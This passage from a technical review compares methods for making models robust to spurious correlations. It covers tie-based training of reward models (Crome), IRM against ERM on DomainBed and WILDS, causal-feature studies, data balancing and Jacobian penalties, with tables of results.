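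To make the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. The better version is labelled "preferred". For the second kind, Srivastava and colleagues attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so a difference in clarity no longer matters, but a difference in length remains. Training on the tie discourages the reward model from using length, and nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. The method relies on the reward model also ignoring these features when the answers do address the question.

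Let Δ now be the difference between the scores of two answers, and let σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) be the modelled probability that people prefer the first. The loss is −log σ(Δ) if the first answer is better, and

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

for a tie, which is lowest at Δ = 0. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only those new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

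They compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. All three reward models started from the language model Gemma-2-9B and compared answers in pairs. The table shows how often each one ranked the better answer first on RewardBench, a standard test.

| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
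| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Across six combinations of starting model and type of reward model, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, although Crome did worse on hard chat in three of them. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the edits for these results. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, made them instead, the gain in the setting shown in the table fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points, so part of the benefit depends on the quality of the edits.

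A second test, reWordBench, changes the wording or adds irrelevant text without changing which answer is better. Crome beat the other methods on 21 of 23 such changes. However, its accuracy was 19.8% lower in relative terms than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. Because these drops are similar, much of Crome's advantage on the altered text comes from being more accurate in general.

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version without ties. It did worse on both tests than every version with them, much as editing X1 alone leaves weight on X2 in the running example. Ties made with unrelated questions gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties paired the better answer with a rewrite of the worse one that matched the better answer's content but kept the worse answer's style.

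## Do invariance methods beat ordinary training on real data?

On most benchmarks built from real data, IRM and similar methods do no better than well-tuned ERM. They do better in some tests where a spurious relation reverses, but in several of those the researchers chose settings using data from the test environment or trained the invariance method on rebalanced data.

### DomainBed and WILDS

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test bed for methods that are trained on several environments and tested on a new one. Earlier studies had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms on seven image datasets, using each environment in turn as the test environment. They tried 20 random settings for each combination of algorithm and test environment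 and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out validation** holds out each training environment in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the settings with the highest average accuracy on the environments held out.
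- **Test validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test environment. Nobody could do this before deployment, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat it only as a reference point.

Averaged over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one percentage point under any model-selection rule. With training validation, ERM averaged 67.0% and IRM 66.0%. IRM was ahead only with test validation, by 69.2% to 68.9%, and that lead came from Coloured MNIST.

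| Selection rule | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, other six datasets | IRM, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

ERM also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 85.7% to 84.5% on PACS, a dataset of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. For the natural images, they trained every method on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies. Like a directional Jacobian penalty, this augmentation requires someone to decide which changes preserve the label. Ordinary training in DomainBed therefore already included some protection against shift.

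In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, cameras and years. They chose settings with a separate validation set that had its own shift. In the wildlife data, for instance, the training, validation and test photographs came from different cameras. The table shows six of the datasets. The scores are accuracies, except for the wildlife data, which uses an F1 measure that penalises both missed animals and false identifications.

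| Task | What differs at test | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Camera | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batch | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Year and region | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile reviewer | Reviewer | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
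| Toxic comments, worst group | Share of each demographic group | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

IRM scored below ERM on eight of the nine datasets where Koh and colleagues ran both. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was six to eight points for the tumour data, but the losses on wildlife and cell images are too large to be noise. IRM scored higher on the ninth dataset, toxic comments, but this is weak evidence for its penalty because Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to their implementation, which showed the model more examples from the minority groups.

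ERM left plenty of room for improvement. Its accuracy on tumours fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at the new one. A drop like this can also happen because the new data are harder, so where possible Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test environments. In detecting wheat in photographs of fields, that model scored 63.3% on the test regions, compared with 49.6% for one trained only on other regions, so most of that gap is due to the shift. They left out a dataset of New York police stops because its gaps between racial groups and locations remained even after training on the groups with the worst results.

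In 2025, Yoshida and Slavakis still described IRM variants as often failing to beat well-tuned ERM. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often wins on realistic benchmarks. The training environments are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even when they are, those features may predict poorly in the environment where the model is to be used.

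### Benchmarks in which spurious features keep working

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that Coloured MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the others, it mainly changes what the images look like. For example, a model trained on photographs may fail to recognise a cartoon dog even though no misleading cue has changed its relation to the label. IRM has little to remove in such cases, and Ahuja and colleagues' analysis of covariate shift gives no reason to expect it to beat ERM.

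A spurious relation has to change a lot before ignoring it lowers the error at deployment. In the running example, suppose that s = 10 at deployment and X2 = kY + noise of variance 1, so that k = 1 is the relation seen in training and k = −1 is the reversed environment. The table gives the mean squared error at deployment of three predictors, whose errors on the pooled training data are 15, 4.0 and 0.94.

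| k at deployment | Causal (1, 0) | Equal weights (0.5, 0.5) | ERM (0.06, 0.94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 12.8 | 19.7 |
| −1 | 10 | 32.8 | 73.6 |

ERM beats the causal predictor until k falls to about 0.31, so X2 can lose two thirds of its slope and still be worth using. At k = 0.5, the predictors with lower training error also have lower error at deployment, but at k = 0 or −1 they have higher error at deployment.

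In the first pattern, which researchers call "accuracy on the line", models with higher accuracy on data like the training data also tend to have higher accuracy under shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), argues that benchmarks with this pattern lack the kind of shift that makes spurious features harmful. If so, ERM's success on them isn't evidence that it copes with spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that in a useful test, non-causal correlations must reverse or become sufficiently weak relative to noise.

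Averages can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. In some cases these groups made up more than half of the shifted test set. Such a search will find some groups by chance, but the examples within these groups had a recognisable common meaning, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

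DomainBed's score for Coloured MNIST is the mean over three test environments, which hides large differences between them. When the reversed environment is one of the two used for training, colour matches the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, so ERM relies on shape and can score 75%. When the reversed environment is used for testing, ERM relies on colour and scores about 10%. The mean of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, close to both the 52.0% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured and the 50% expected from guessing.

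*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports a related experiment that added an environment to the data. When colour correlated with the label in the same direction as in most of the other environments, a wide gap remained between typical and worst accuracy. When the correlation was reversed in the added environment, the gap became much smaller for all the baseline methods, so the choice of environments mattered more here than the choice of algorithm.

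### Choosing settings without the test environment

Tuning explains the results on Coloured MNIST well. With test validation, IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points, so it did learn to rely on shape with some of its 20 settings. Training validation didn't select those settings because relying on colour gives higher accuracy in the training environments. Leave-one-out validation did even worse. Coloured MNIST has only two training environments for each test, and holding one out leaves IRM with no second environment to compare.

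On the other six datasets, tuning explains much less of the gap between IRM and ERM. IRM was still behind ERM when both used test validation. In WILDS, IRM also did worse than ERM, even with a validation set from a shifted environment. Koh and colleagues found this kind of validation set at least as good as one from the training environments, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found training validation better than leave-one-out, which holds out one training environment at a time. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of environments may explain the difference. Their wildlife data come from 323 cameras, so a held-out camera is probably similar to a new one, whereas accuracy on held-out cartoons is a poor guide to accuracy on sketches.

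Better tuning does not always fix ERM either. Tan and colleagues tracked ERM throughout training on three text datasets in which the relation between a text's source and its label reversed at test. Its worst-group accuracy under the reversal never came close to its accuracy on data like the training data, so early stopping would not have fixed the problem, even with access to the test data. Worst-group accuracy before the shift also predicted accuracy after it poorly, even among runs that differed only in their random seed.

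Pretraining complicates the comparison further. DomainBed fine-tunes a network already trained on another large image collection. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization does not address pretrained weights, although a fair test should not leak information about the test environment. In DomainBed, ERM scored 97.8% on the photographs in PACS but 78.0% on the cartoons and 79.1% on the sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the pretraining data probably also included many photographs.

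Whether a larger pretraining dataset helps depends on which environments it covers. In the running example, more data from the two training environments would leave ERM's weights at (1/16, 15/16), but adding data in which X2 relates differently to Y would reduce the weight on X2. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warns against assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

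A few labelled examples from the deployment environment can be enough to choose between the causal and ERM predictors. If we compare them on five examples from the reversed environment and keep the one with the lower average error, we choose the wrong one less than 1% of the time. With one example, we would be wrong 17% of the time.

Kostin and colleagues analyse this strategy for linear regression. The user starts with several sets of features that might be invariant, fits a predictor for each on plentiful training data, and uses the labelled deployment examples to choose or combine them. Let Δ be the gap in deployment error between the best candidate and the next best. Their procedure needs a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/Δ, and they prove that no algorithm can reliably do better. Ordinary cross-validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ². Causal knowledge is most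 useful when the shift is large, because large shifts separate the candidates' errors. The guarantee also requires that deployment inputs not differ too much from training inputs, because otherwise errors in estimating each predictor could grow.

### Do causal features transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind invariance methods without relying on an algorithm to find the stable features. They used 16 tabular classification tasks covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted each task's features into groups based on published research and expert advice. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the label and are unlikely to be influenced by it. The wider "arguably causal" group adds plausible causes, including features that may also be effects of the label. In the diabetes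 task, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect.

They then trained standard models on each set of features and tested them in new environments. The main results, allowing for statistical error, were:

- In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy, both in the training environments and in new ones.
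- In all 16 tasks, the wider causal set did at least as well as the narrow one.
- In 7 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.
- In all 5 tasks with clear effects of the label, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments.

The drop in accuracy between environments was no smaller for models trained on causal features either. The only exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model had a smaller drop because it always predicted the most common label. Nastl and Hardt had classed only 5 of the 7,491 features in that task as causal, so the model had little information to predict from.

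Nastl and Hardt found that IRM, REx and three related methods did not beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks with enough training environments. However, they selected models mainly by accuracy in the training environments, and this selection rule hides IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST. ICP identified any causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

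Mistakes in classifying features as causal do not easily explain these results. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added others to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets for each task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

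Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the datasets do not meet the conditions under which causal predictors should do better. They examined three tasks with some of the largest gaps between models using only causal features and models using all features. Many of the features classified as causal had the least stable relation to the label, including place of birth and race as predictors of income, while many non-causal features were stable. Either the features were misclassified or unmeasured causes differed between environments. Nastl and Hardt likewise concluded that the theory is sound but its assumptions rarely hold in such data, so on either account someone choosing a method has little reason to expect causal predictors to do better there.

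To show when causal features do help, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1, the model with all features had the lower error. When s became −1, the model that used only x did.

Suppose that x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1, and b·r has variance V. At deployment, the full model has an error of 1 + (1 − s)²V, and the causal model has an error of 1 + s²V. The causal model is better only if s is below 1/2, so the non-causal relation must lose more than half its strength. But if the simulation is read as a structural equation, r is a cause of y, and changing s changes the labelling rule. The simulation therefore shows that dropping a feature helps if its coefficient changes enough, whatever its causal role.

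Nastl and Hardt argue that full models may succeed because the environments are reweighted versions of one another, in which case the best classifier in one would be the best in all. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, but it can fail if they also depend on the label, as in the running example, where the reversed environment is a reweighting of the training data. The full models' success therefore suggests that the relation between features and label changed too little in these tasks to make the unstable features harmful.

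### Balancing the data and retraining the last layer

If the training data record the spurious attribute, a simpler remedy is to remove its correlation with the label. In the pooled data of Coloured MNIST, colour matches the label in 85% of examples. We can balance the data by keeping, for each label, all the examples where colour does not match and an equal number where it does. Colour then no longer predicts the label, while shape still matches it 75% of the time, so ERM will rely on shape without any invariance penalty. Balancing this way discards 70% of the data. Upsampling avoids this loss by showing the network each mismatched example 5.7 times as often as each matched one, but the network may then memorise the repeated examples.

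Another way to use balanced data is to retrain only the last layer. A network is first trained in the ordinary way, then its representation is frozen and a new last layer is trained on a small balanced dataset. In the running example, suppose the representation keeps both X1 and X2, and the new layer is trained on equal numbers of examples from the s = 10 environment and the reversed one. The correlations of X2 with X1 and Y cancel, so least squares gives exactly (1, 0). The method cannot recover a stable feature that the representation has discarded.

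*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) found that many algorithms learned representations that were invariant across the training environments but not in new ones. In other cases the error came from the head, and holding the representation fixed made it possible to identify and reduce that error.

Tan and colleagues compared these remedies with IRM on their three text datasets. Half of the examples were positive overall, but the share of positives was about 20% in one source and 80% in the other, and these shares were swapped in the test data. The table shows accuracy on the worst group after the swap.

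| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Death in hospital, from clinical notes | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Last-layer retraining | 85% | 35% | 58% | 60% |
| Upsampling | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The spurious relation reverses in these tests, as critics of other benchmarks recommend, but IRM gained only two points over ERM, which is within the variation between runs. This may be because class proportions differ so much between the sources, which can make IRM treat even a stable symptom of the label as unstable. Tan and colleagues conclude from their analysis that predictions should be independent of the source within each class. But a method that aims for this by matching the distribution of features within each class averaged only 56%.

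Balancing also makes some of IRM's apparent successes hard to interpret. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, Coloured MNIST and Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dog breeds against backgrounds that change at test time. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Method | How training examples were sampled | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious, hardest version |
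|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | At random | 25.1% | 23.7% | 54.9% |
| IRM | Equally from each environment | 64.6% | 84.4% | 35.2% |
| Feature alignment (DANN) | Equally from each environment | 66.4% | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| eX2L, best version | Equally from each group | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.3% |

IRM scored 61 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds, but the two methods were trained on differently balanced data. Five methods with quite different penalties used the same environment-balanced sampling on Waterbirds and all scored between 84.4% and 85.6%, which suggests that the sampling accounts for most of the gain. ERM's score was also unusually low and varied by 21 points between runs, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had obtained 60% with standard regularisation. On the hardest version of Spawrious, IRM scored about 20 points lower than ERM despite the balanced sampling.

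### Jacobian penalties and invariance methods on the same shift

Gains from separate studies are not comparable because the studies test different shifts. Rajput's Fashion-MNIST test adds noise along known directions, and Grunenwald and colleagues' text study reverses a shortcut. In the running example, we can make a direct comparison by applying both kinds of shift to the same predictors. The noise shift in the table keeps the pooled training data and adds independent noise of variance 15 to each feature at deployment. This raises the error of a predictor with weights (a, b) by 15(a² + b²).

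| Predictor | Weights on (X1, X2) | Error with noisy features | Error in the reversed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.06, 0.94) | 14.2 | 73.6 |
| Isotropic penalty, λ = 15 | (0.21, 0.58) | 9.4 | 44.4 |
| IRMv1, λ tends to infinity | (1, 0) | 30 | 10 |
| Always zero | (0, 0) | 30 | 20 |

The isotropic penalty is the best linear method under the noise because its λ equals the noise variance. IRMv1 does no better there than always predicting zero, because it depends entirely on X1 and the noise variance of 15 is as large as the variance of X1. In the reversed environment, IRMv1 has less than a quarter of the isotropic penalty's error. A benchmark with only one of these shifts would make one family of methods look clearly better.

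The eX2L method of Medina and colleagues gives a partial comparison on images. It trains one classifier to predict the label and another to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background. For each classifier, it computes a heat map of the image regions that raise the score of the correct class, and it penalises overlap between the two maps. Like a directional Jacobian penalty, eX2L uses outside knowledge of what the model should ignore. However, training treats the gradients in the heat maps as constants and changes only the features they multiply, so eX2L is not a Jacobian penalty.

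The best versions of eX2L beat IRM by about three points on Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds and by 31 on the hardest version of Spawrious. But eX2L had labels for the spurious attribute and sampled equally from every combination of label and attribute. Medina and colleagues found this sampling critical to eX2L's success. Group DRO, which used the same sampling, came within two points of eX2L on Waterbirds and within four on Coloured MNIST. So eX2L's lead over IRM reflects both the extra labels and the penalty.

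Some studies compare IRM with a method called "adversarial" that does not perturb the inputs. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted damaging drill-bit vibrations from surface measurements and tested their models on wells absent from the training data. In their adversarial method, one network is trained to identify the well from the features, and the representation is trained to prevent this. Compared with the baseline, the adversarial method improved performance by 10% and IRM by 8%, while detection of severe vibrations rose from 20% to 60%. IRM helped in this real application, but the study compared it with feature alignment, not with a penalty on sensitivity to the input.

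Xin and colleagues' domain-wise adversarial training combines the two families. It trains a model to resist changes to its input, but uses environment labels to choose those changes. A fair test against IRM would give both methods the same environment labels, sampling and selection rule, and include both a shift in noise and a reversed spurious relation.
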